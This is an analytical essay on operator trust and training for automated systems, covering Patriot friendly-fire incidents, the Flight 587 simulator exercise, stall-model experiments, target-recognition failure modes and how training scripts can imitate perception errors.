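Hawley and colleagues wanted operators to learn how reliable the system was, what caused its errors and in which situations those causes arose. Developers would first have to test the system well beyond the conditions it handled easily and be honest about the results. Expert instructors would then have to explain to trainees why each decision was right or wrong. The researchers were not sure that even well-prepared operators could adjust their trust to the situation, and they asked for experiments to find out.

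Some faults will escape any such programme. Drawing on the engineer Jens Rasmussen, the researchers point out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the system will behave when it occurs. Training may also miss a known fault, as a Patriot failure in 1991 suggests. Ding recounts that a timing error reduced the system's tracking precision during long continuous operation, and a Scud hit a US barracks in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. A training simulator running the same software would probably not have revealed the error if staff restarted it for each class.

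Patriot had a trainer embedded in its real equipment, as the Army now wants for its vehicles and cockpits. Hawley's team found this trainer unsuitable for building expertise, especially midway through training. An automated system does not let a beginner progress from simple manual tasks to harder ones, because the machine does most of the work from the start. Crews often arrived at the Army's more advanced training facility needing extensive remedial work.

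The team therefore organised a demonstration with soldiers from an operational unit, using separate training equipment, new teaching material and expert instructors who closely supervised practice. Armed Forces Journal reports that the results were positive but gives no scores. Units can now obtain the extra equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

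### The Post-Deployment Build 6 test

The Army wrote a large software update, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, Hawley's team watched a unit prepare for the software's operational test. Hawley and Mares (2007) report in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* that the unit completed its training events but that individuals and crews did not reach their performance objectives, a shortfall that a record of completed sessions would not have shown.

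According to Hawley, friendly-fire engagements were still far too frequent in the test, as were the conditions that lead to them, such as lost network connections and tracks that the system dropped or matched wrongly. Many of the human errors seen in Iraq occurred again.

The test does not establish that training was the main cause, even though the errors persisted after the Army changed the software. The new software still dropped and mismatched tracks, and the crews were poorly prepared to deal with these faults, so the effects of software and training cannot be separated. Hawley had warned that inadequate training would make it impossible to judge how much the software changes had helped.

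The Army's evaluators concluded that operating the updated system required more than the current training standard provided, but the request to release the software mostly left out the human problems and included the usual assurance that all was well. Hawley quotes J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's chief operational tester, who drew the same conclusion about training from a later Patriot test.

### What had changed by 2017

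Hawley credits the Army with several improvements by 2017. The most important, in his view, was its acceptance that Patriot is not always right. The Army had also increased oversight of firing decisions. Training included incidents similar to those of 2003, and instructors taught operators how to query the system to confirm or reject a classification.

Most of this was added to the old courses, though. The Army had not lengthened training substantially, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced situations their training had not explicitly covered.

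The 2006 report had warned of this pattern. Crews seem to have learned the failures staged in training better than the general skill of noticing when the machine is wrong. However, Hawley gives no counts, so his account cannot show whether the errors became rarer. Unfamiliar situations would also probably produce more errors under any form of training.

Hawley is sceptical of simulators as a remedy. People often propose frequent simulator sessions for operators whose skills fade because the machine normally does the work. Hawley writes that perhaps the most serious objection is the difficulty of training for extreme situations, which are the ones that require a skilled person to intervene. Routine practice does not always develop the necessary skills. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, and he thinks it is in many respects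 unreasonable to expect such supervision to be reliable.

This is one very experienced specialist's judgement, and he cites no simulator experiment to support it, but it fits the two shootdowns. A trainer could have reproduced the Tornado's wrong label fairly easily, but was unlikely to have combined interference between radars with a launcher procedure that was only a week old.

### Training or acquisition

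Ding, a political scientist writing in the Texas National Security Review, places the cause much earlier, in how the armed forces buy software. In his view, they usually follow a fixed sequence of requirements, design, development, testing and use. Operators try the system near the end, when changing its basic design is slow and expensive, so known hazards remain and the Army leaves the crew to deal with them.

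Ding's best example is Patriot's trouble with IFF. The system had done poorly at identifying friendly aircraft in training exercises before the war, and the Defense Science Board could not understand why the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have reduced the risk substantially, because they would have had too little time and information to overrule the machine.

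He makes a similar case about the US cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show the rate of change in altitude, so operators had to work it out by comparing readings taken at different times. An engineer on the project had argued years earlier for an indicator that would show this rate. A simulator could have let crews practice the calculation under pressure, but the indicator would have made that practice unnecessary.

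Ding's argument about training is weaker for the Tornado than for the F/A-18. The RAF board found that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, and a crew can learn to wait. Waiting would have required neither new software nor much extra information, if the board was right about the minute. Narrower classification criteria would also have saved the aircraft, so either remedy might have been enough.

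For the F/A-18, changing the design was a better remedy than training. Training might have taught the officer what his order would do, but Weapon Safe removed the need to remember it. Ding concedes that the false track itself was hard to foresee in development, which limits how much talking with operators earlier could have helped.

The two explanations overlap, since Hawley's team also traced the crews' errors to decisions by designers and testers. Ding relies heavily on Hawley's work, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Both describe a fault that the testers knew about but the crews did not. Instructors can reproduce a machine's known errors in training only if the developers disclose them. Acquisition was probably the deeper cause, because it left the fault in the system and kept it out of the training.

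Testing can give false reassurance in the same way as training. Government auditors found in 1988 that crews in Aegis trials could work out the general direction, timing and type of the test threats. The threats came from a predictable area, and aircraft left the range shortly before an attack began. Trainees in a simulator can predict a failure just as easily if, for example, the aid fails only after the instructor has changed the weather.

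### Hindsight and secrecy

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had given the order. It found that he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias. The board knew that an F/A-18 was in the interceptor's path, but the officer saw a ballistic missile and had seconds to act.

Hindsight can distort recommendations about training. Investigators study the engagements in which trusting Patriot was fatal, while the nine in which it was right receive much less attention. A crew trained to wait a minute might have spared the Tornado but let a ballistic missile through. Investigators can identify something that training left out, but they cannot determine from an accident inquiry how often crews should overrule Patriot, because that depends on how often each kind of error occurs and how much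 harm it does.

Hawley can partly answer the charge of hindsight, because in 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper on the dangers of automated air defence. A specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Hawley himself thinks that researchers can predict only the kinds of error that will occur, not when or how many. He also had a stake in the outcome, since he had given the warning, investigated the accidents and proposed the remedy.

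Hawley's account is difficult to check because the Army's inquiry reports are classified, and the public knows some of their findings mainly from phrases he quotes. The British Ministry of Defence's summary appears to support him, as it also describes crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust Patriot, but both descriptions may well come from the same source, because their wording is almost identical and the British and American investigators shared information.

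### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also uses Aegis, shot down an F/A-18 from the US aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. The US Navy's investigation, published in 2025, found that an identification system had failed and that the data link through which ships and aircraft share their tracks was degraded. It also identified a change of watch and a lack of integrated training between the ship and the rest of the carrier group.

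The equipment faults resemble those in the Tornado case. A crew would normally use IFF and a shared air picture to correct a wrong identification, and both were impaired. A change of watch can add to the problem, because the new team has to learn from the outgoing one which equipment it can trust and which aircraft are due to return.

An instructor could script all of this without reproducing the internal workings of any recognition software. The simulated IFF would stop responding, some friendly tracks would disappear from the data link, and a new team would take over partway through the exercise. The faults would need to occur together, since a crew that loses only IFF can fall back on the data link. Aircraft crews and controllers from the carrier would also have to take part, because they might know that an aircraft was friendly when the ship's crew did not.

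However much the group had trained together, the Gettysburg crew may never have seen this combination in a trainer. If they had not, the Navy could add the scenario at modest cost. If they had practised it and still fired, the practice did not transfer to combat, and more of it would be a poor remedy.

The US lost three F-15Es over Kuwait in 2026, apparently to friendly fire. The incident does not help to settle the matter, because the term "friendly fire" does not specify what the operators saw, what they had practised or whether any equipment had failed.

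## What flight simulators taught pilots outside their validated range

Patriot crews went to war without practising how to handle errors that testers already knew about. American Airlines tried to avoid such a gap in the late 1990s by training its pilots for rare emergencies in a simulator. But after one of its aircraft crashed in 2001, investigators concluded that one of the exercises could have taught the pilot at the controls a dangerous response.

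### How a simulator computes flight

A flight simulator works out each aerodynamic force on the simulated aircraft from a formula such as

force = ½ × ρ × V² × S × C

where ρ is the density of the air, V the airspeed and S the wing area. The coefficient C depends on the aircraft's shape and on how it meets the air, and the simulator looks it up in tables from the manufacturer. Two of the main inputs are the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and sideslip, the angle by which the nose points to one side of the direction of flight. The software adds up the forces, calculates how the aircraft accelerates and turns, and then consults the tables again for its new position, many times a second.

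A simulator's validated range consists of the conditions in which somebody has checked it against real data. Outside that range the software still needs a value for C, so it may repeat the last one in the table or continue the trend. Suppose a table ends at 14 degrees angle of attack with a lift coefficient of 1.4, after rising by 0.1 per degree. Continuing the line gives 1.8 at 18 degrees. A real wing may have stalled by then, meaning that the airflow has separated from it and lift has dropped, perhaps to 1.1. The simulated aircraft would fly on where the real one would fall. (These figures are only illustrative.)

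In a 1997 letter, Airbus's chief test pilot wrote that simulators were "particularly inaccurate for large sideslip angles" and that pilots might draw the wrong conclusions from using the rudder in them. The letter appears in *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash. The FAA's approval tests did not cover extreme bank and pitch angles because manufacturers had supplied no flight data for them. The FAA set no limit beyond which a simulator no longer counted as a copy of the aircraft, and it left each airline to judge whether its own simulators could support exercises at such angles.

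### Flight 587

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, took off from New York's Kennedy airport behind another large jet and twice hit its wake turbulence, the disturbed air behind it. At the second encounter, the A300 was banking 23 degrees to the left, and the wake would have rolled it about 10 degrees further. The first officer turned the control wheel rapidly to the right and pressed the right rudder pedal. He then pushed the pedals fully in alternating directions until the tail fin broke off, 6.5 seconds after the first push, under about twice the maximum load expected in service under the certification rules. The NTSB found that the aircraft would have stabilized itself if he had stopped at any point before then.

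The rudder, a hinged panel on the fin, swings the nose sideways. It also rolls the aircraft, but only after a delay, because sideslip has to build up first. A pilot who uses it to level the wings can easily push too far and then overcorrect.

American Airlines had trained its pilots to recover from steep banks in a simulator exercise that began with a departure behind a heavy jet and the usual warnings about wake turbulence. When the instructor pressed a button, the simulated aircraft rolled about 10 degrees one way and then past 90 degrees the other way. To make sure it rolled that far, the software disabled the rudder and roll controls until the bank reached 50 degrees or ten seconds had passed, then restored them over 1.3 seconds. The pilots did not know this, and instructors told them to react quickly. The first officer of Flight 587 had done this training four times.

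The main distortion therefore came from a script that overrode the output of the aerodynamic tables. Accounts differ on whether the exercise also left the validated range. American's simulation manager said that the manoeuvres had stayed within valid data. But in 1997 a flight operations manager at the airline had warned in a memorandum that the simulators did not accurately reproduce flight at high angles of attack and were "very likely" to give pilots false confidence. The FAA could not settle the question without flight data.

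The NTSB thought pilots could have learned several wrong things from the exercise. It made a wake look capable of rolling an A300 onto its side, although pilots of large airliners who reported real encounters between 1988 and 1999 usually estimated banks of 30 degrees or less, and never more than 60. It made large control movements look harmless, because at first they did nothing. It also gave pilots a reason to hold the controls at full deflection until they began to work. In the real aircraft the controls worked at once, and the first officer may have mistaken the sudden roll to the right for the second, bigger roll he knew from the simulator. If so, he was countering the effects of his own inputs while believing they came from the wake.

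In December 2002, six pilots from the investigation flew the exercise repeatedly. On the first attempt, all six used full wheel and some rudder, and three recovered before the bank reached 90 degrees. They then tried set methods, from partial wheel without rudder to full wheel with full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees for every method. Six pilots are too few to measure a small difference, but a trainee would not have learned from these results that a gentle input worked better than a violent one.

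The simulator also had a plainer error in its rudder pedals at 240 knots, an ordinary climbing speed. The real pedals should stop after 7.9 degrees of travel at that speed, but the simulator's moved between 10.3 and 18.9 degrees because the software made the control cables too stretchy. Some of the pilots did not feel a stop at all.

### How much the training contributed

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the failure of the fin under loads that the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs" created. It named characteristics of the A300-600's rudder system and elements of American's training programme as contributing factors. It found only that the exercise "could have" caused the first officer's misconceptions.

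The A300-600's rudder system was unusually sensitive. At 250 knots it had the lightest pedal forces of all the airliners the investigators compared, and the aircraft responded twice as strongly to a given pedal movement as at 165 knots. At the speed of the accident, the pedal reached its stop after about 30 per cent of the travel a pilot would feel when checking it on the ground. The first officer may have thought he was using a third of the available rudder when he was using all of it. Nobody had trained A300-600 pilots in how the pedals' travel and sensitivity changed with speed.

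Board members disagreed about the order of the two factors. The staff draft put the training first, and a majority reversed the order. Carol Carmody, who dissented with one colleague, pointed out that investigators had found no unusual rudder use by the first officer before he took the course. A captain who had once questioned the first officer's rudder inputs on another aircraft recalled that he insisted the course had taught him to fly that way. Carmody also argued that the rudder system had caused no trouble in about 16 million hours until a pilot with this training flew it.

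That last argument is weak. Sixteen million hours is roughly the combined total for the A300-600 and the related A310. In 1991, five years before American started developing its course, the crew of a German A310 moved the rudder back and forth during a loss of control and overloaded the fin. The older A300 models, with heavier pedals, had no such events in nearly ten million hours. The design was dangerous without American's exercise, though the exercise may have made this pilot more likely to overload the fin.

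An accident report like this one can show where the simulator differed from the aircraft and that the pilot's actions matched what the simulator rewarded, but not what he would have done without the training. He tended to overreact to wake turbulence, and the classroom course also encouraged pilots to use rudder in some recoveries, though the instruction on its videotape was to do so smoothly and in small amounts. American employed more than 10,000 other pilots, and the report does not compare those who had flown the exercise with those who had not. The NTSB defines negative training as training that leaves people performing worse than if they had received none. There is good reason to suspect that Flight 587 involved negative training in this sense, but nobody has measured the effect.

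American Airlines kept the upset exercises but dropped the heavy-jet scenario. The instructor now puts the simulated aircraft into an unusual attitude, freezes it, discusses it with the pilot and then hands over the controls. The NTSB suggested that a simulator without motion, or even a simple computer display, might teach awareness of upsets with less risk of teaching something false.

### Building a model of the stall

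To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose to reduce the angle of attack, even if the aircraft loses height. In a simulator with poor stall data, another method may also work. A columnist in Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* recalls an airline where a senior manager wanted pilots of the DC-8, an early jet, to recover by adding power instead. The method worked in the company's old simulator. When a crew deliberately stalled a real DC-8 on a check flight, both pilots left the nose high and the aircraft descended out of control. This is one man's account of a crash that killed a former colleague, but it is a clearer example than Flight 587 of a simulator that was wrong outside the range of its data.

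By 2019, US airlines had to train pilots to recover from full stalls, nearly always in simulators. For many aircraft, the flight data needed to simulate those stalls did not exist. *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training* (Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues) used a Boeing 737-800 simulator to test whether engineers could model stalls well enough for training without that data.

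The existing model behaved well up to the stick shaker, a device that warns of a stall by shaking the control column. Beyond that point, the simulated aircraft mostly pitched up and down and hardly rolled. Boeing built a replacement from hundreds of real stalls and added random roll so that no two simulated stalls were alike. Another company built a "representative" model without 737 flight data, using computed airflow, wind-tunnel tests of similar aircraft and the advice of a test pilot who had often stalled 737s. The company weakened the simulated aircraft's stability and controls above the stick-shaker angle and added random roll and yaw. A fourth version added Boeing's random roll to the existing model.

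Nine test pilots, nearly all of whom had stalled a 737 or its naval version, flew all four models without knowing which was which. They rated 13 statements about each, and the ratings differed significantly between models on only one, about how much the aircraft rolled. Ratings of that statement also varied widely between pilots. The existing model did not roll off at low altitude, yet three pilots agreed, one of them strongly, that it had rolled off enough to need significant control. Some pilots thought the stronger rolls would be negative training, while others had seen such rolls in the real aircraft and wanted trainees to experience them. Most agreed that the airframe shaking was too weak, although the researchers had already multiplied it by 2.5; one said that in a real stall he could not read the instruments.

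### Training on one model and checking on another

Schroeder and colleagues then divided 45 airline pilots into three groups of 15, which trained on the existing model, the representative model and Boeing's model respectively. Before any training, the pilots flew what they thought was a familiarisation flight, during which a 74-knot tailwind built up over five seconds and caused a surprise stall. Although they had all just heard the correct procedure in a briefing, only 10 of the 45 followed it completely, and 19 held the nose down until the warning stopped. One pilot kept saying "get the nose down" without doing it, and could not explain why afterwards.

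The choice of model affected how dangerous this surprise looked. Pilots lost about 600 feet on average with the existing and the representative models, and more with Boeing's. The existing model also produced smaller rolls, so an instructor who had only that model would have overestimated how well pilots cope.

The pilots then practised announced stalls until an instructor judged them proficient, and took a check on Boeing's model, which stood in for the real aircraft. The average pilot in every group reached the desired standard. Instructors' ratings and the number of repeated stalls did not differ significantly between groups. Recovery times in the low-altitude check differed significantly, with average times 2.8 seconds apart for pilots trained on the representative model and pilots trained on Boeing's. At high altitude, weaker evidence suggested that the training model affected whether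 pilots tried to correct the roll before lowering the nose.

These results suggest that a good instructor can teach a simple, known procedure on an imperfect model, but they do not show that the models are interchangeable. With 15 pilots per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and Schroeder and colleagues had not worked out how large an effect it could detect. The check was also another simulation in the same cockpit. Such comparisons can isolate the effect of a training model, which an accident report cannot, but they cannot reveal an error that all the models share. Two such errors were the weak shaking and the lack of real acceleration, which let a pilot swing through more than 1 g in a high-altitude recovery without feeling it.

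The experiment also did not repeat the surprise stall after training, so it does not show whether practice on any of the models would have helped the 35 pilots who had not followed the procedure the first time.

### Why the trainee cannot see the edge

When a simulated aircraft goes beyond the range of its aerodynamic data tables, the display gives no sign of it. The horizon keeps moving smoothly and the instruments agree with one another, because the software calculates all of them from the same wrong numbers. Comparing instruments, which can help a pilot find a faulty one in flight, therefore makes the simulator's error look correct.

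Trainees may also notice something odd without realising that the simulator is wrong. Five of the six pilots who tried American's exercise remarked at least once that the controls did not respond, but a trainee who had been told to expect a powerful wake would reasonably blame the wake. In the stall experiment, pilots who had trained on the existing model recognised that Boeing's model behaved differently at high altitude, but only when they flew it afterwards. An airline pilot would normally get that comparison only in a real stall.

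The instructor is in a better position to tell when the simulator has left its validated range, because the software calculates the angle of attack and sideslip and can compare them with the limits of the data. Schroeder and colleagues added both angles to the instructor's screen, and US rules have since required that the instructor be warned when an upset exercise leaves the validated range.

### From aerodynamics to recognition

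A trainer that runs a target recognition model on rendered sensor imagery has the same basic weakness. The graphics software will draw any scene and the model will label it, whether or not anyone has checked that the real model labels real scenes of that kind the same way. If the gunner's infrared and daylight views come from one database, they will agree even where both are wrong.

Scripted failure injection could have the same problem as American's exercise. If a script keeps a wrong label on the screen whatever the gunner does, the gunner would learn that checking is useless, much as pilots may have learned from the disabled controls that even large inputs did nothing at first. The trainee's corrective actions have to work in the simulator whenever they would work in the real vehicle.

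Flight simulators are a poor guide to defining the validated range for a recognition model. An aircraft's behaviour depends mainly on a few continuous quantities, such as angle of attack, sideslip and airspeed, so engineers can plot where they have data and say that an exercise went four degrees beyond it. There is no agreed list of the conditions that cause a recognition model to make errors. Mud, haze, a camouflage net or an unfamiliar viewing angle may matter, alone or together, and there is no obvious scale for measuring how far a muddy tank under a net lies outside the data. A training simulator could flag simulated fog thicker than any in its tests, but not a condition that nobody had thought to record.

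The representative stall model also relied on the fact that airliners of similar shape stall in broadly similar ways, so engineers could draw on other aircraft and ask a pilot who had experienced a stall. But two recognition models with different training data may fail on different scenes, and experience with one may be a poor guide to the other.

Weapon developers can compare simulation with reality more easily than flight simulator developers can. Stalling an airliner to collect data is expensive and risky, but a weapon developer can repeatedly run a recognition model on recorded images of real vehicles and compare the labels with those the model gives to simulated copies of the same scenes.

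## How learned target recognition fails, and what a script can copy

Developers test a target recognition model on recorded images in which someone has marked the targets. Most of the public tests from 2025 and 2026 used research models and shared image collections, so their error rates probably do not apply to any weapon in service. The causes of error are more likely to apply, because fielded models also learn from examples.

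### Learning the background along with the vehicle

Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested vehicle recognition on MSTAR, a public US collection of these pictures showing ten types of military vehicle. Recent networks identify about 99 per cent of the vehicles correctly. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every picture, which removed the vehicle and left only a narrow frame of ground. A network trained on these frames still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Apparently the ground around each type of vehicle looked much the same in the training and test pictures.

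This shows only that a network can use the background, since Shaya gave this one nothing else to learn from. In a second experiment, on a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicles, Shaya trained ordinary networks on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. They named 96.8 per cent of vehicles correctly in other pictures from those scenes, but only 22.8 per cent in pictures from a factory, an urban area and woodland. Networks that saw only the vehicle did better on the new scenes, at 30.8 per cent. The background had therefore misled the ordinary networks, but most of the drop in accuracy remained without it, so something else about the new scenes must also have caused errors.

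Infrared detectors can pick up stray cues too. Many thermal recordings have a timestamp or compass heading printed over the picture. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, German Aerospace Center, 2026) found that single characters of this text could trigger false detections of drones.

### Viewing angle and gaps in the training data

Shaya also varied the angle at which the radar looked down on the vehicles, while keeping the amount of training data fixed. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away from the test angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of training pictures over more angles did not help.

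In 2021, US Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson described a similar failure, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. He said that an experimental program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

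The 90 per cent was the model's own confidence in its answers: "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time." Simpson did not say that accuracy fell from 90 per cent to 25, or that the Air Force had believed the higher figure, though the headline could suggest either. Defense One gives no accuracy figure for the original conditions and no number of test images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the angle may not be the only cause of the failure. The story is an anecdote, though Shaya's controlled test makes it believable.

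A training set may also include pictures of most vehicles from a given angle but lack them for a few. When Shaya created such a gap of 45 degrees, the network named the affected vehicles correctly only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when the training set had no pictures of any vehicle from the test angle. It mislabelled 89.5 per cent of the affected vehicles' pictures as vehicles it had been trained on from that angle, and it named those familiar vehicles correctly 68.6 per cent of the time. An operator would see an aid that worked fairly well and would have little reason to doubt a particular label.

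Models trained mainly on civilian pictures do worse still on military vehicles. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, ran public detectors on new military footage from France and Norway. The best came close to 30 per cent average precision, a score that falls with missed targets, false alarms and badly placed boxes. On a stricter version of the score, none reached 10 per cent for small objects seen from the air. The scores somewhat exaggerate the problem, because a detector that found a tank could lose marks for leaving the gun barrel outside its box. The detectors were working outside their training, so the results are a reasonable guide to how a fielded model might perform on an unfamiliar vehicle.

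### Heat, cover and camera settings

Thermal crossover occurs when a target and the ground behind it reach the same temperature and the target fades from a thermal image. *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods* (2022) gives warm motorway asphalt as a likely cause of poor vehicle detection at noon. The asphalt was still warm just after sunset. In Lenhard and colleagues' tests, one detector missed 37.7 per cent of drones without crossover and 65.3 per cent with it. It missed 11.9 per cent of drones against water and 67.8 per cent in urban scenes. The researchers could not fully separate the effects of heat, background and target size, but all seven detectors tested showed the same broad pattern.

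When a vehicle is partly hidden, the pattern of the cover can affect recognition more than the amount. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research institute TNO, describes tests in which grey shapes covered parts of photographs of 18 types of military vehicle. One model correctly named 81 per cent of the uncovered vehicles. With about 80 per cent of the picture hidden, its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points when the cover was broad vertical bars and by 60.2 points when it was thin streaks imitating rain.

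Van Woerden and colleagues then gave another model some extra training on military vehicles. Its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6 to 88 per cent. Under imitation snow, however, it kept on average only 36 per cent of its clear-picture accuracy, where it had previously kept 54 per cent. Multiplying these figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30 per cent before the extra training and 32 per cent after it. The model had become much better in clear conditions and hardly any better in snow, so an operator who got to know it on clear days would be badly prepared for winter. (Grey dots are a crude stand-in for real snow, and the researchers ran each test only once.)

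The camera can cause errors. Thermal cameras adjust their contrast automatically, and in one of Lenhard and colleagues' recordings the detector lost a drone when the contrast changed abruptly, although the drone stayed visible. A detector can also do worse on pictures from a camera it wasn't trained on. A detector trained on one camera scored 0.459 on pictures from a second camera that had filmed the same flights, while a detector trained on the second camera scored 0.690.

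### How a scripted failure reaches the screen

A script can inject failures without reproducing any of these causes. The injection software copies the simulator's list of objects and their true identities, changes some entries and sends the result to the trainee's display as if a recognition model had produced it. Researchers in automated driving call such software a perception error model. *CoPEM* (2022) describes a model that first sets whether the machine detects an object and then adds an error to properties such as the object's position. The settings can vary by area, with fewer detections and larger errors far from the sensor.

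A scenario author can fix the errors in advance, an instructor can trigger them during the session, or a program can draw them at random from chosen rates. An error may be a missed target, a false alarm, a wrong label or a late detection. Late detections are easy to overlook when writing a script. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a test on a real road in which the perception system was late to detect a stop sign partly hidden by a person.

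The author also decides when each error starts and ends, and how often errors occur. An error can begin at a set time, when the vehicle reaches a certain bend, or when the trainee is busy with something else. On the ATLAS touchscreen, a miss would leave one small image out of the column, and a false alarm would add one. If the display shows a confidence score, the author has to make that up too.

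### What one miss implies about the next

Suppose a script misses 10 per cent of targets, each independently of the others. A real model misses 2.5 per cent of targets in the 80 per cent of encounters with good contrast, and 40 per cent in the other 20 per cent. Its average is the same:

0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 40% = 2% + 8% = 10%

Out of every 100 targets, the real model misses ten, and eight of those ten are in poor contrast. A miss is therefore good evidence that contrast is poor. If the next target appears in the same conditions, the chance of missing it as well is

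(8/10) × 40% + (2/10) × 2.5% = 32% + 0.5% = 32.5%

Under the script it is still 10 per cent. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table.

| So far in this encounter | Script: chance of missing the next target | Real model: chance of missing the next target |
|---|---|---|
| No targets yet | 10% | 10% |
| One target detected | 10% | 7.5% |
| One target missed | 10% | 32.5% |
| Two targets missed | 10% | 39.4% |

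A trainee who practised with the script would conclude that a miss is isolated bad luck. After spotting a tank the aid had missed, the trainee would deal with it and go back to assuming that nothing is there when the aid reports nothing. With the real model, the gunner should keep searching by hand until the contrast improves. The script would also encourage too much searching in good contrast, where the real model misses only one target in 40.

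The example uses invented figures, with a larger difference between good and poor conditions than Lenhard and colleagues measured for thermal crossover. Their results imply that if only crossover varied, one miss would raise the chance of another only from about 54 to 57 per cent. But the detectors' misses also clustered in particular places. Along the front of one building, all seven detectors tended to miss the same drones.

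Failures also seem to persist over short periods. *TRIM* (2026) used activity inside a driving system's detection network to predict missed objects, and its predictions were only modestly worse for 1.5 seconds ahead than for the present moment. They were far too unreliable for a warning light, because a setting that caught 95 per cent of failures also raised an alarm in about 76 per cent of cases with no failure.

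A scriptwriter can imitate such runs of misses. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) used a Markov chain with two states, one in which the simulated machine reports an object and one in which it does not. The chain has a set chance of switching states at each step, and if that chance is small, misses come in runs. The script still needs to link those runs to something in the scene, or the trainee will learn that misses come in runs without learning when to expect them.

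### What the trainee can see

When thermal crossover hides a target, a second look at the thermal image may not help, but another kind of camera might. In one example from *WiSARD* (2023), a study of aerial search and rescue, a detector using ordinary images found people on rocks whom a thermal detector missed. In another, only the thermal detector found a person partly hidden by vegetation. Operators therefore need to know which other camera is likely to help in which conditions.

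If a script deletes the marker from a warm, sharply outlined tank, trainees will learn that a glance at the thermal picture is enough to catch a miss. That works for failures like the one after the contrast change, when the drone was still plain to see, but not for crossover. The scriptwriter can avoid teaching this by changing the picture along with the marker, for example by lowering the tank's simulated temperature to match the ground.

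Trainees also need to learn which surroundings call for more care. The simplest error model in *EMPERROR* (2024) drops objects at a fixed rate for each class, so it cannot reproduce errors that depend on the rest of the scene. In the drone tests, such a model would miss objects of a given class as often over water as in a town, and a trainee could reasonably conclude that the background does not matter.

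In *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models*, Zhu and Feng (2025) trained a model to predict which vehicles in road traffic would be missed by detection software using lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The model bases its predictions on the positions and sizes of nearby vehicles, which can block the sensor's view. Zhu and Feng compared it with simplified error models, which commonly drop vehicles at random, with a probability that increases with distance. In simulated traffic-light control and the reconstruction of vehicle paths, the trained model gave results close to those from the real detection software, while the simplified models gave substantially different ones. The study had no human operators, but it shows that the pattern of misses can affect whatever depends on the detections.

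### Confidence in a wrong answer

A model's confidence scores are calibrated if, for example, its answers with a score of 0.8 are right about 80 per cent of the time. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, calibration often breaks down when conditions change. Wrong detections may get high scores and correct ones low scores, and the problem can vary with the type and size of object. The Air Force model, with 90 per cent confidence and perhaps 25 per cent accuracy, was an extreme case. Shaya also describes the network's wrong names for missing vehicles as confident, but reports only the names it chose, not its scores.

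Developers can partly correct the scores. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses an experiment on street scenes with added fog in which recalibration made the scores more trustworthy, although the detector still located objects less accurately than in clear air. Even well-calibrated scores would not warn an operator about a missed target, because the display shows scores only for objects the detector has found.

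A scriptwriter could easily give wrong labels low confidence scores because that seems natural. This would teach trainees to check only labels with low scores, a habit that would have led them to accept most of the Air Force model's mistakes. Giving every wrong label a high score could teach them to ignore the score even where it is useful. To avoid both errors, the scriptwriter needs records of the scores the real model gave its right and wrong answers in each kind of condition.

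### The case for scripts

Scripts are cheap, and they are also repeatable, so an instructor can show two crews the same wrong label at the same moment and compare how they respond. A failure produced by a model running inside the simulator may not recur if the second crew approaches from a slightly different direction.

Scripts are also useful for practising responses to rare events. In the example above, a crew training with the real model would see it miss three targets in a row about once in every 78 three-target encounters, on average, while an instructor with a script can stage such a run on the first morning. A script can also present something that has never happened, such as a new kind of camouflage that an enemy might use against the system. These exercises can be worthwhile even if the script's error rates are wrong, provided that the instructor tells trainees not to take those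 rates as a guide to the real system.

Scripts can also draw on logged failures. For automated driving, *PEM* (2023) ran perception software on recorded journeys and built an error model from the mistakes. A weapon developer could log each missed or mislabelled target with the range, background, temperature and confidence score. An instructor could also show trainees the original thermal recording with the model's actual output on top. The clustering of errors, the visibility of the target and the confidence scores would be real, but trainees could not turn the sensor or drive closer to check.

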